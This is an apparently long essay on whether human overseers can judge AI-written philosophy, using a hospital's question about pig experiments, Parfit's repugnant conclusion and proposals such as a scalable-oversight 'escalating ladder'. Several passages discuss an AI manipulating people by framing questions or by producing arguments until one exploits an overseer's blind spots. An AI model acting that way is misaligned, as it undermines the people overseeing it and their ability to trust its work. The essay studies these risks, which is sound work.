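# Who can judge AI philosophy? Metaphilosophical competence as a skill for human overseers

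## Why AI philosophy needs human judges, and what they must be able to do

AI systems now write philosophy on request, including arguments about what people ought to do. A human overseer directs this work and must decide whether to accept it, reject it or send it back. This decision requires metaphilosophical competence, which is the ability to tell good philosophical work from bad, and real progress from apparent progress, even on questions whose answers the overseer does not know.

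Suppose a research hospital asks an AI system whether its laboratories may use pigs in medical experiments. The system writes a four-page defense of the practice. It argues that pigs bred for the laboratory would otherwise never have lived, so the experiments take nothing from them that they would have had. The argument is clearly written and answers two objections, and the person overseeing the system has never seen the case put quite this way. She can't look up the answer, so she must decide whether to accept the argument and let it shape the hospital's rules, reject it, or send it back with a note that the same reasoning seems to permit breeding children for experiments.

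A mathematician in her position can have a computer check the proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its library of formal mathematics, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), and the certification did not depend on anyone finding the argument persuasive.

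*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a conceptual question as one for which people have no realistic access to the true answer and no widely accepted method for reaching it, but can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Questions about ethics, free will and consciousness qualify. The paper's clear examples of non-conceptual questions include whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is true. Whether a chemical causes cancer is also non-conceptual, because experiments can settle it.

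Many subjects mix the two kinds of question. In voting theory, whether a set of axioms contradicts itself is a matter for proof, while which properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual question. Whether a formal definition captures the idea people started with is also conceptual. Even a Lean proof raises this question, since somebody must confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant. This is easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians agree on the statement, but there is no agreed formal statement of what it is to wrong a pig.

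Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and a long-standing writer on AI safety, drew the contrast more sharply in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), where he called philosophy in a sense "the opposite of math". A proof can end any mathematical debate, perhaps after a few more rounds of finding and repairing flaws. Dai likens this to the complexity class NP, roughly the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A philosophical debate may never be settled, however many rounds it goes through. He also compares philosophy to Jürgen Schmidhuber's General Turing Machine, an idealised computer that can edit its earlier output. The machine solves a problem if it eventually stops editing and the remaining output is correct, but an onlooker never knows whether the current output is final. If the comparison holds, overseers can accept a philosophical conclusion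 only provisionally.

Whether the hospital may use pigs is a question of first-order ethics, which is about what is right or wrong, good or bad. Someone with first-order ethical expertise knows the moral theories and the published arguments about animals, and has practice in reaching verdicts. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how people should do it and what counts as doing it well. One metaphilosophical question is how much a strong intuition about pigs should weigh against a tidy theory that contradicts it. Anyone who reaches a verdict on the four pages assumes some answer to that question. But the overseer doesn't need to be a scholar of metaphilosophy. Having a theory of what philosophy is, even an elaborate one, is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a good referee for a philosophy journal.

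### Where the concern came from

Dai described how he came to the subject in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023). A childhood interest in science led him to the philosophy of science, then to probability theory, which seemed to give scientific reasoning a formal basis, and then to decision theory, which seemed to underlie probability. He made some progress on the last two but found them very hard to solve fully. By about the age of 35 he was asking what philosophers are doing when they produce something like decision theory, and whether AIs would have to be good at it. In 2019 he had written that a powerful AI, or a civilisation of people and AIs, could follow wrong philosophical ideas and waste an astronomical amount of the future's potential.

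The phrase "metaphilosophical competence" was in use by 2018, when *My take on agent foundations*, a forum post, interpreted the mathematical research programme at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as an attempt to specify that competence formally. The post was motivated by a worry about "epistemic pits", wrong conclusions in which a reasoner gets stuck. Its main example is the logical induction criterion, a condition on how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims that it has not yet proved. If the probabilities are treated as market prices, a permanent error is a pattern that some trader could exploit for unlimited profit, and a reasoner meets the criterion only if no trader can do so. The post treats this as an exact definition of never getting permanently stuck. But the definition only describes reasoning in the limit, so it doesn't help someone who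 has to judge a few pages of philosophy within days.

By 2023 Dai was puzzled that so few other people were working on metaphilosophy. He reported the views of four people in AI safety, mostly from private conversations. One expected the first advanced AI, if it was aligned, to quickly make digital copies of human minds and leave the philosophy to them. Another was fairly sure that their own unpublished idea would work but had no time to discuss it. The other two took the problem seriously but spent most of their effort on other things. The subject has since drawn more attention. In a 2026 podcast interview, the research organisation Forethought discussed with Dai whether people must solve metaphilosophy before trusting AIs on crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether the wisdom of AIs will inevitably lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

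"Solving" metaphilosophy is much harder than judging a piece of philosophy well. Dai, writing about how humanity might settle its values, thought the task seemed to need an account of the right way to deliberate that is convincing enough for everyone to eventually agree with it. An overseer has to make decisions long before anyone has such an account.

Others are more hopeful about what AI will do for the field. In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, the philosophers Clay and Ontiveros argue that AI tools could affect philosophy as much as the invention of writing did, and that progress will probably speed up. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives one reason for optimism, which is that philosophy is mostly a priori. Nobody needs a laboratory to work out the right choice in Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle about rational decision,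 so an AI could get a long way by thinking alone. But this also means that no experiment would expose a wrong answer to Newcomb's problem, so whoever assesses the reasoning has to catch the error.

Testing AIs on philosophical cases where people are already confident of the right view does not seem to avoid that burden, because writing the answer key takes the same judgement that the key was meant to replace. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that this approach dodges the question of which method people should use to assign the "right answer" labels in the first place.

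### Carrying concepts into unfamiliar cases

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, starts *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) from a familiar difficulty in machine learning: a system trained on one range of cases must also handle cases outside it. He observes that people have a similar difficulty with concepts. They learn to apply "knowledge" or "honesty" to ordinary cases and become unsure about strange ones. Philosophers then propose a general principle, test it against intuitive judgments about cases, and revise the principle or the judgments until they agree, a state called reflective equilibrium.

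Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. He thinks that people would, on reflection, care a great deal about whether AIs were manipulating them, and that systematic manipulation of humanity would be a catastrophe. But philosophers have no well-developed account of where influence becomes manipulation. Brainwashing clearly counts, while emotional rhetoric is a less obvious case. An AI that can predict and steer a person's reactions far better than any parent or advertiser will face dilemmas that people have never had to settle in ordinary practice. It may be unable to ask for guidance because the situation is too complicated for a person to follow or because there is no time. Asking may also be a problem in itself, because the AI can foresee that presenting the question one way will lead the person to answer A and presenting it another way will lead them to answer B.

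If an argument's presentation determines the overseer's verdict, her approval is weak evidence that the work is good, and she needs a way to notice when a well-written argument has persuaded her more than its content warrants.

Carlsmith deliberately writes "human-like" philosophy where others might write "correct" philosophy. He doubts that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practice to pigs in medical experiments. People may still care that the extension happens in their way, even if they can't say what their way is. On this view, the overseer of the hospital's four pages is asking whether people would endorse the reasoning if they reflected well. If there is a moral truth to find, she is also asking whether the reasoning reaches it. Nobody has settled which view is right, so the ability to judge philosophical work has to be useful under both.

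He also thinks the worry has limits. An AI does not need subtle philosophy to recognize that killing people, lying about its motives and escaping human control are plainly bad. People often get philosophical questions wrong, usually without disastrous results. Humanity does not have to solve ethics, or even know how to, before it builds advanced AI. His remaining concern is a smaller class of questions on which a mistake could become permanent, such as questions about manipulation or early decisions about how to govern a world with advanced AI.

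The difficulty with those is evaluation. Forecasters can at least practise on short-range predictions and grade them later. Carlsmith points out that ethics provides no such feedback, and that a consensus among philosophers is not ground truth, meaning an independently known correct answer. One of his remedies is to draw on the best human ability to evaluate philosophical reasoning, including reasoning that people could not have produced themselves, but he does not say who has that ability.

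### A claim in three parts

One answer is that the overseers of AI philosophy need, above all, the ability to tell when philosophy has made progress, even more than expert knowledge of ethics. This assumes that such a skill exists, that it is distinct from first-order ethical expertise, and that it is scarcer or more useful than that expertise. None of the writers above makes all three claims. The answer combines premises from different people, some of whom would resist the rest of it.

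Cooper and colleagues come closest to defending the claim that this skill exists. They hold that judging philosophical arguments is less contentious than judging philosophical conclusions. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most good overall. Bob might object that it gives counterintuitive verdicts in cases such as the trolley problem, or that it breaks down when the quantities of good are infinite. A reader with no settled opinion of utilitarianism can see that the objection about intuitions is more central, that the one about infinity is harder to dispute, and that the latter is almost irrelevant if Alice has restricted her theory to finite cases. As support, they note that few of the large debates have ever ended, yet both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important. They later collected expert ratings of such critiques.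 When opponents respect the same arguments, that suggests they share a standard, but it doesn't show whether the standard leads to truth or only reflects a common education.

*My take on agent foundations* makes a stronger claim, that philosophical progress is as objective as scientific progress and occurs when a simple new theory fits people's intuitions much better than the old one did. A commenter objected that the post conflated separate abilities. The commenter defined metaphilosophical competence as the ability to reason about how philosophy should work, and said a person could discover an excellent procedure for doing philosophy without being able to carry it out efficiently. The author replied that rationality, philosophical competence and metaphilosophical competence blur into one another, so that enough of any one brings the others. The author would therefore probably reject the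 claim that metaphilosophical competence is a distinct skill. The commenter then conceded that enough philosophical competence would, more likely than not, bring enough metaphilosophical competence.

Neither of them was discussing expertise in ethics as such, so moving from their dispute to that comparison requires a separate argument. One such argument is that conceptual questions also arise about consciousness, decision theory and voting, so an ability that works across all of them cannot consist in knowing moral theories. But Cooper and colleagues also claim that an argument is easier to evaluate when the judge sees it among the existing arguments on the topic. For the pig argument, a specialist in animal ethics can supply that context, because they know which replies philosophers have already made and how those replies fared. If most good judgement depends on this kind of context, the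 supposed general skill may be a collection of skills specific to particular topics.

Dai's *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025) supplies the premise for the claim that good judges are scarce. He rates human beings in general as rather low in philosophical competence, and he sees a resulting conflict with corrigibility, an AI's readiness to accept correction from people. The more faithfully a system accepts correction, the more depends on whether the people correcting it are right. This is a reason to want better judges, but it does not show that good judges are rarer than good ethicists, because Dai's low rating covers ethical reasoning too. His 2023 complaint does not show this either, because he was counting people who take an interest in metaphilosophy, and plenty of people may judge philosophy well without having heard the word.

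The claim that a general ability to judge philosophy is more useful depends on the range of work an overseer will see. Carlsmith's examples include manipulation, honesty, the governance of space, and decision theory in negotiations between AIs. An ethicist's training covers some of these topics well but hardly touches others. A general ability to judge would therefore be more useful to an overseer who reviews work on many topics than to one who reads only about animal experiments.

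### What the word has to mean

A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* called metaphilosophy "hopelessly broad", since anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem arrives at it by definition. He suspected that there might be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. He also doubted that people get better at philosophy by reflection alone, because they are bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. He expected that building a company would clear up more of his own philosophical confusions than thinking in isolation. Dai replied that he had also considered that there might be no correct way, and wished more people would study that possibility. He asked for examples of philosophical questions that anyone had clarified by building things.

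The complaint is fair against the 2018 post, which used the word for nearly every kind of good reasoning. Dai's 2019 essay suggests a way to narrow it. He divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing new ideas and arguments, evaluating existing ones, and updating, in light of what has come up, the hidden mental state that governs how one proposes and evaluates. When an AI does much of the proposing, the overseer's job is to evaluate, and metaphilosophical competence in the narrow sense is skill at evaluating. She need not be able to write the four pages, formalise philosophy or say what philosophy ultimately is.

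Dai's division also points to a risk in this narrower definition. He considered training a model to imitate human evaluation and then searching for the arguments it scored highest, but he could not see how anyone could be confident of avoiding disaster while leaving out the other two activities. A human judge with fixed standards faces a similar danger, because an AI can keep producing arguments until one exploits her blind spots. Her competence must therefore include some willingness to revise her standards when a new argument exposes a fault in them, and the ability to tell such an argument from one that merely flatters her or wears her down.

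This definition is specific enough that people could turn out not to have the skill. A person who has it should judge well on animal ethics and also on personal identity or decision theory, including questions on which she holds no view. If people turn out to judge well only in the fields they have studied, the hospital needs an ethicist rather than a general judge of philosophy.

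## Arguments over whether progress can be judged without knowing the right answer

An overseer with no view about animal experiments can recognize progress on the question only if there is some sign of it that she can detect without knowing the answer. Philosophers disagree about what counts as progress in their subject, so they would tell her to look for different signs. In *Thinking about Progress*, Dellsén, Lawler and Norton find that optimists and pessimists about philosophy rarely say what they mean by progress and so tend to argue past each other. They also distinguish progress from evidence of it. Growing agreement among philosophers, for instance, might be evidence of progress without being progress itself.

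### Agreement on the big questions

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers measures progress by "collective convergence to the truth". He takes a field's big questions at the start of a period, such as how the mind relates to the body or what the fundamental principles of morality are, and asks how much more the field agrees on the answers at the end. He concludes, partly from survey data, that philosophy has converged much less than the hard sciences. He accepts that there are other kinds of progress, and that philosophers now understand the reasons for and against the main positions far better than they used to.

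An overseer who used this measure would ask whether informed people are moving toward the conclusion she is judging. But Chalmers has in mind periods of a century or two, and the hospital needs its rules sooner. The movement also counts as progress only if it is toward the truth. Chalmers notes that philosophers have moved toward atheism, which a theist will regard as regress. Someone with no opinion about God can observe this shift without being able to tell whether it was progress.

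Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, doubts that agreement among philosophers is evidence of truth. She starts from Condorcet's jury theorem: if the members of a group judge a factual question independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. On a yes-or-no question, the majority of 101 people is right about 98 percent of the time if each person is right 60 percent of the time, but only about 2 percent of the time if each is right 40 percent of the time.

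The value of a consensus therefore depends on whether philosophers are right more than half the time. Smith argues that on many questions there is no good reason to think they are, because people gather and weigh evidence in ways that favor what they already believe, and intelligence does not prevent this. In a 1979 experiment that she cites, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, and each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing. She allows that philosophers may be reliable on some questions but sees no practical way to find out which. Her argument gives an overseer a reason not to accept a conclusion merely because most philosophers hold it, though it doesn't show that philosophers do worse than chance.

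### Answers to narrower questions

Daniel Stoljar is more optimistic. In an article for OUPblog, he distinguishes the topics of philosophy, which last for centuries, from the questions people ask about them, which change. In 1960 W.V.O. Quine asked, in effect, how words can have meanings if behavior must determine those meanings but doesn't. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have since given up the premise that behavior must determine meaning. Stoljar counts Quine's question as solved, although people still argue about how meaning fits into the natural world.

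The hospital's four pages raise a puzzle of the same kind. The defense of the experiments treats breeding a pig and experimenting on it as a single act, and on that understanding these three statements cannot all be true:

1. Breeding a pig for experiments can wrong it.
2. An act wrongs a creature only if it leaves the creature worse off than it would otherwise have been.
3. A pig bred for experiments is no worse off than if it had never lived.

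The AI system keeps the second and third statements and rejects the first. The overseer's remark about breeding children is a reason to reject the second instead, since nearly everyone agrees that such children would be wronged. She might also object that breeding and experimenting are separate acts, because a pig that already exists would be better off if the laboratory left it alone. Either objection defeats the argument as it stands. On Stoljar's account, she has helped to answer a question without deciding whether the hospital may use pigs. She relied on a moral judgment about children, but people on both sides share it.

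Such answers may be only a small amount of progress, however, because rejecting a claim often tells people less than establishing one would, as Dellsén and colleagues point out. They also describe a pure problem-solving account, which they adapt from theories of science, where a research tradition, or even a single philosopher, determines what counts as a problem and what counts as a solution. Someone with lenient standards could then correctly report that philosophy has solved a great deal, and a philosopher could make progress just by deciding that an unsolved problem doesn't matter. To avoid this, Dellsén and colleagues suggest that Stoljar could count an answer as progress only to the extent that it adds to what people know, but an overseer applying that version has to tell knowledge from mere opinion.

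### Truth, knowledge and understanding

Dellsén and colleagues also offer an account based on truthlikeness, a measure that combines how accurate a theory is with how informative it is. "The Earth is a sphere" is strictly false, but it is more truthlike than "the Earth is not flat", which is true but barely informative. They apply the same idea to ethics. Even if utilitarianism is false, its claim that lying is wrong whenever some alternative would produce a better balance of pleasure over pain may capture more of the moral truth than the safer claim that lying is sometimes wrong.

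On this account, an overseer shouldn't dismiss a detailed theory because of one counterexample, or be alarmed if it divides people. If every philosopher accepts a theory with a truthlikeness of 0.5, and a fifth of them then move to a rival with a truthlikeness of 0.8, the average truthlikeness of their views rises to 0.56 while agreement falls from 100 percent to 80. But nobody can observe these numbers directly. The overseer can see how detailed a theory is, but to estimate how close it is to the truth, she needs some idea of what the truth is.

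If progress is instead the growth of knowledge, a lucky guess doesn't count, and philosophers must have good grounds for what they believe. The overseer would examine those grounds. But Chalmers observes that in philosophy an opponent can usually reject one of the premises without giving up much, whereas denying a mathematical axiom or a well-replicated observation means giving up a great deal. Either philosophical knowledge is rare, or a theory can be well supported even when its premises are this easy to reject, and somebody has to explain how.

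The remaining account identifies progress with understanding, which Dellsén defines as the ability to explain or predict something correctly. An overseer could ask whether, after reading the four pages, she can explain what would make an experiment wrong and predict the verdict on a new case. But her answers must also be correct, and she can't judge that by her confidence, since a false theory can generate confident explanations too. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, uses a less demanding idea of understanding, counting it as progress when people learn what follows from the various moral theories, whether or not any of the theories is true.

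An overseer can look competent on one of these accounts but not on another. Someone who is excellent at tracing implications will do well by Mintz-Woo's standard and solve puzzles like the one about the pig, but she may keep working out the details of a false theory without noticing that it is false. A person whose moral intuitions are almost always right could tell which of two theories is closer to the truth. However, she might miss that the argument for it was circular, and so credit its author with knowledge he doesn't have.

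### The case for a neutral judge

Those who think an overseer can judge well without knowing the answer can point to the many faults she can find in an argument whether or not its conclusion is true. She can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises and whether the argument depends on an unstated premise. She can also check whether an objection bears on the argument, and whether the author answered it or only mentioned it.

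Mintz-Woo builds an account of moral expertise on this difference. His "strong" moral experts know which moral position is correct and draw sound conclusions from it. "Weak" experts know a range of positions that might be correct and reliably work out what follows from each. They can't tell whether their conclusions are true, but the better ones can tell whether an argument is new and whether it matters. He thinks moral philosophers are well placed to be weak experts, but avoids claiming that they are strong ones.

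Chalmers describes something similar when he says that an argument has "dialectical power". Such an argument has premises whose support doesn't depend too closely on the conclusion, so it might move someone with no opinion even if a committed opponent rejects it. In his experience, many philosophers can agree that an argument is good in this sense while disagreeing about whether it is ultimately persuasive. This fits Cooper and colleagues' view that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. They add that a single feature, such as how central an argument is to the issue, is sometimes easier to judge than the argument as a whole.

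But even if weak moral experts are neutral about a conclusion, they have to know the moral theories, and that knowledge is a large part of first-order ethical expertise. Mintz-Woo's distinction therefore separates knowing ethics from knowing which ethical view is true. It doesn't show that someone who has never studied ethics could do the weak expert's job. An overseer trained in logic and decision theory would notice an invalid step in the hospital's four pages, but might not know that philosophers had already answered the argument.

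### A worked example

The repugnant conclusion, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in 1984, is an objection to total utilitarianism, the theory that the population with more total welfare is better. For example, population A might have 10 billion people with excellent lives, each with a welfare of 100 on some scale, for a total of 1 trillion. Population Z might have 20 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, each with a welfare of 0.1, for a total of 2 trillion. Total utilitarianism implies that Z is better, which many people find impossible to believe.

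| Step in the argument | What a neutral judge can assess | What needs ethical judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Total utilitarianism ranks populations by their total welfare. | Whether this describes the theory fairly | Nothing |
| 2. Population Z has a larger total than population A. | The arithmetic, and the unstated assumption that enough tiny amounts of welfare exceed any large amount | Whether welfare really adds up in this way |
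| 3. Total utilitarianism therefore implies that Z is better than A. | Whether this follows from steps 1 and 2 | Nothing |
| 4. Z is not better than A. | Whether the premise has support apart from a dislike of utilitarianism | Whether the intuition is compelling, and how much it should count |
| 5. Total utilitarianism is therefore false. | Whether this follows from steps 3 and 4 | Whether to accept it or to reject step 4 instead |

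Besides checking the argument's logic, a neutral judge can use the assumption in step 2 to see which version of utilitarianism the argument threatens. Some philosophers hold that an excellent life is worth more than any number of barely good ones. A utilitarian who adopted that view would no longer be adding up welfare in the ordinary way and would escape the objection. The judge can also identify which step a reply attacks. Defenders of utilitarianism might say that nobody can imagine 20 trillion people, so the intuition about them is worthless, or that a life barely worth living is better than it sounds. Both replies attack step 4. Replying that Z will never exist misses the point, because the theory ranks every possible population, unless the defender is willing to restrict it to likely ones.

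She can also work out the unwelcome implications of the alternatives. Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their members' average welfare, avoids the repugnant conclusion. But if everyone alive has a terrible life with a welfare of -100, adding a billion people at -90 raises the average, so the theory implies that the world has improved. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can verify this implication, whatever they think of utilitarianism.

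She can't use these methods to settle which of the two consequences is worse. Mintz-Woo leaves such weighing to members of the public, who should compare what he calls "baskets of theories and implications" in light of their own values. That is reasonable when philosophers are informing people who will then make up their own minds. But at the hospital, somebody must decide whether the argument shapes the rules, so the overseer has to do the weighing herself or hand it to someone else.

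### Where neutrality runs out

In the worked example, only the fourth step looks seriously open to dispute, but the outcome depends on it. How much the objection counts also depends on what the judge already believes about ethics. A utilitarian who thinks intuitions about strange cases are a poor guide to morality will rate the repugnant conclusion as a minor problem, while someone who thinks a moral theory has to fit such intuitions will rate it as close to a refutation. The two can agree on every entry in the middle column of the table and still rate the argument very differently.

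Cholbi (2018) goes further in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, arguing that moral expertise consists at least partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. If utilitarianism is correct, for example, a moral expert must accept it and use it in her advice. A judge who is neutral between theories would then not be a moral expert. But Cholbi is writing about people whose moral advice others ought to trust, and giving such advice is only part of what an overseer does. She is commenting on the reasoning when she sends the four pages back because the argument proves too much, though she is in effect giving moral advice when she accepts them into the hospital's rules.

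Cholbi also reports a distinction by the philosopher Julia Driver that supports the other side. Driver separates three groups: people who reach correct moral judgments, people who behave well and people who have insight into the nature of morality. Cholbi compares them to people who speak a language fluently, people who know its grammar and people who write good poetry in it. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. An overseer might resemble the grammarian, who can find the mistake in a sentence but is not especially good at deciding what to say.

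The neutral checks are also less useful when the work is good. An AI system that rarely makes logical errors could write a valid, well-informed defense of the pig experiments and an equally valid attack on them. Both would pass the checks, and the overseer would learn only that the question is a real one. Chalmers describes something like this among human philosophers, whose arguments tend to produce "sophisticated disagreement". Critics eliminate the crude versions of a view, and its defenders replace them with versions that survive the criticism. A neutral overseer can help eliminate the crude versions, which is a large part of the work when the drafts are bad.

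### The regress

Choosing a standard of progress is also a philosophical judgment. An overseer who looks for understanding rather than convergence has taken a side in an unresolved dispute, and someone could ask how she knows she chose well. They could ask the same about any standard she cites in reply.

*The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) raises this worry about the practice of judging philosophical work purely by the finished text. If expressivism is correct, and ethical claims do not correspond to moral facts, there is no truth to check the text against. A tradition running from Socrates through Kierkegaard and Nietzsche also holds that philosophy is partly a matter of how a person engages with a question. On that view, the hospital's four pages could be flawless and still lack something, because nobody struggled with the question to write them. An overseer who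 marks only the text assumes that both positions are wrong.

This shows that the overseer can't have a standard free of philosophical commitments, but she may still be able to judge. Scientists also use methods they already trust to decide which methods to trust, and they can still tell a good experiment from a bad one. The overseer could begin with cases that almost everyone regards as progress and discard any standard that gets them wrong. One such case is Edmund Gettier's demonstration in 1963 that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. Philosophers agree on this result, which answered a narrow question. Dellsén and colleagues think it plausible that some later theories of knowledge are closer to the truth than the theory that knowledge is justified true belief.

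She can't use such cases to decide what to do when the accounts disagree, as they do about a detailed and original theory that hardly anyone accepts. She could follow Chalmers and recognize several kinds of progress, but then, as Dellsén and colleagues point out, she needs a way to weigh one kind against another, which is a further philosophical choice.

The regress is a weaker objection to the idea that judging philosophy is separate from expertise in ethics. Choosing between understanding and convergence as a standard is mostly a question in the theory of knowledge, and an expert on animal ethics has no obvious advantage in answering it. Expressivism is an exception because it concerns the nature of morality, which many ethicists have studied and most logicians have not.

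### Finding someone to trust

The hospital might avoid all this by finding a person with good moral judgment and doing as she says. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert asked McGrath, a Princeton philosopher, when people may adopt someone else's moral view. A student who believes a history lecturer about which Nazi was the worst is relying on the lecturer's knowledge of what each of them did. McGrath calls this impure moral deference, and few people object to it. In pure moral deference, both people know the relevant facts and one trusts the other's moral judgment. Her example is a man who knows all about factory farming and sees nothing wrong with it, but believes that eating meat is immoral because his wife told him so.

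People find the second case odd, although nobody would find it odd if he let his wife choose the route because she has a better sense of direction. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the difference by likening moral deference to deferring to an epistemic peer, someone no better placed than oneself to know the answer. McGrath sees nothing wrong in principle with pure moral deference. If moral questions have correct answers, some people may well be better at finding them. She thinks the special difficulty is identifying those people.

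Philosophers call this the credentials problem. The husband can test his wife's sense of direction by whether they arrive, and a layperson can check a weather forecaster in the same way without knowing any meteorology. But to check a moral adviser's past advice, a layperson has to decide whether it was right, and anyone who could do that reliably would have little need of the adviser. Cholbi notes that experts can use their own knowledge to appraise one another, so they don't need to take each other's word. This doesn't help an outsider, who first has to know which group contains the experts.

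Some philosophers have suggested judging advice by how people's lives go after they take it. This might work for advice about a friendship or a career, but it works badly for advice about how to treat pigs, because their treatment is what is in dispute. In every case, somebody also has to decide which changes in a life are improvements.

The same problem arises one level up, when the hospital's board has to appoint the overseer. Board members who can't tell good philosophy from bad seem unable to tell who can. But part of this skill can be tested, because whether an argument is valid has a definite answer, and so does whether an author relied on an unstated premise, at least in clear cases. A logician could tell the board whether a candidate had found the errors in a set of flawed arguments, which would give the candidate a track record for the neutral part of the job. For the rest, such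 as judging how much the repugnant conclusion should count against total utilitarianism, the board is in the same position as the layperson looking for a moral expert.

It would also be unsafe to infer one ability from the other. The biases that Smith describes affect how people weigh evidence on questions where they already have convictions. A candidate could be perfect at spotting fallacies in arguments on topics they have no convictions about and still have these biases.

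### Whether philosophy is an ordinary science

How much an outsider can do also depends on how different philosophy is from other subjects. The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks it is not very different. According to the forum post *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, he regards philosophy as a non-natural science, like mathematics. In his view, it aims at knowledge and advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre. Its methods differ from those of the other sciences no more than theirs differ from each other. Theoretical physics might even be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics.

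If this is right, the hospital can treat philosophy like any other specialist subject. A physicist or mathematician who reviews the four pages can use some of her existing skills, because the methods overlap. Where those skills aren't enough, she can ask the specialists, as she would ask a kidney doctor about kidneys. The post also concludes that AI systems able to automate the other sciences could automate philosophy.

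Wei Dai takes the opposing view. In a 2023 remark that the post quotes, he says that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the methods of the two don't look very similar on the surface. He is therefore suspicious of the idea that the same AI techniques would happen to work equally well for both. If he is right, a successful career in science is weak evidence that someone can judge philosophy, and an outsider to philosophy might not notice which of her habits were misleading her. The post sets out Williamson's position at length, but its author thinks Dai is more likely to be right.

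A commenter on the post challenged Williamson's side by asking why, if philosophy is just another science, the understanding of its methods lags so far behind. Researchers have partly formalized science and mathematics but have nothing comparable for philosophy. Williamson could answer that sciences mature at different speeds. But an overseer has to work with the methods available today, and a science whose methods nobody can yet state is not much easier for her to judge than a subject with exceptional methods.

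### A standard specific to people

Both sides of that dispute can assume that there is one right way to do philosophy, whether or not anyone has found it. Carlsmith doubts this, at least for ethics. He suggests that different alien species would probably converge on similar ways of arguing that a new technology is safe, because some ways of reasoning lead to better predictions than others, but might not converge on how to extend a concept such as honesty to new situations. He expects the same of some questions outside ethics, such as whether people should keep using an old concept once science has changed their picture of the world. Teaching an AI system to do philosophy well may therefore be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

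On this view, if the standard for a good extension of moral practice comes from how people would reflect, the credentials problem changes. An overseer reflects in roughly the human way, so she has some access to the standard that a brilliant alien philosopher would lack. But Carlsmith also thinks different people might refine and extend their values in different ways, even after ideal reflection. He compares the question "whose version of philosophy?" to the question of whom an AI system should be aligned to, and does not try to answer either.

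The hospital has to face this question when it chooses an overseer. Suppose two candidates make no logical errors and know the literature on animal ethics equally well. On reflection, one always lets a strong intuition about suffering override a tidy theory, and the other does the reverse. If Carlsmith is right, there may be no fact about which of them judges the four pages better, and the board would be choosing whose way of reflecting will govern its laboratories.

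## Whether people can recognise better philosophy than they can write

An AI system may eventually write better philosophy than its overseer, however carefully the hospital chooses her. She can still direct it if she judges philosophy better than she writes it. The generation-evaluation gap is the difference between how well someone can judge work and how well they could produce it. This gap is wide in many fields. For example, plenty of people can tell a good novel from a bad one but could never write a good one. Any plan for people to oversee AI systems that argue better than they do depends on a similar gap in philosophy.

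Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, gives the fullest recent version of such a plan in *Can AI do philosophy?*, his 2026 guest post for Forethought. He had already argued under that name, in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. This would be reckless if the AIs reflected badly, so he needs the plan to work.

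### The escalating ladder

The plan starts from the claim that people recognize good philosophy more easily than they produce it. Adelstein's example is Derek Parfit, the philosopher behind the repugnant conclusion. Readers can see that Parfit's philosophy is very good without being able to match it. If this holds generally, human philosophers can grade AIs that are somewhat better at philosophy than they are, and developers can use the grades to improve the AIs until the philosophers can no longer assess further progress. Those AIs then grade the next generation, and the cycle repeats. Adelstein calls this an escalating ladder and likens it to scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check.

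The graders are supposed to reward skill, whether or not they agree with the conclusion. A philosopher who opposes all animal experiments should give the hospital's four pages a high mark if the reasoning is excellent. Adelstein makes an exception for conclusions so wrong that the reasoning must have failed somewhere, such as that the Earth is flat. He also suggests using several different AIs to train the next generation, and trusting the conclusions the resulting systems agree on.

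He thinks AI systems now answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but not as well as PhD students. If he is right, philosophers who grade today's AIs are still judging work below their own level and have not yet had to judge work above it, which the plan depends on.

Adelstein thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that people could, in principle, build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. One of his doubts is that these AIs might never agree, because an ideal Kantian, who bases morality on duties that bind every rational being, might be exactly as good a philosopher as an ideal utilitarian. He thinks it is far from obvious that the two would be equally good, since anyone who becomes competent enough in biology comes to see that evolution is true, and ethics might work the same way. But biologists had fossils and DNA that pointed to one answer,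 and ethicists have no evidence that is as independent of their existing views.

He also points out that people know things that no test of consistency could establish. Someone could consistently suppose that the universe began five minutes ago and only looks old, yet people know that it didn't. Philosophical competence must therefore involve more than avoiding contradictions. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the skill is purely formal, but it gives less reason to expect agreement about animal experiments, because people needed no special skill to reject the five-minute universe.

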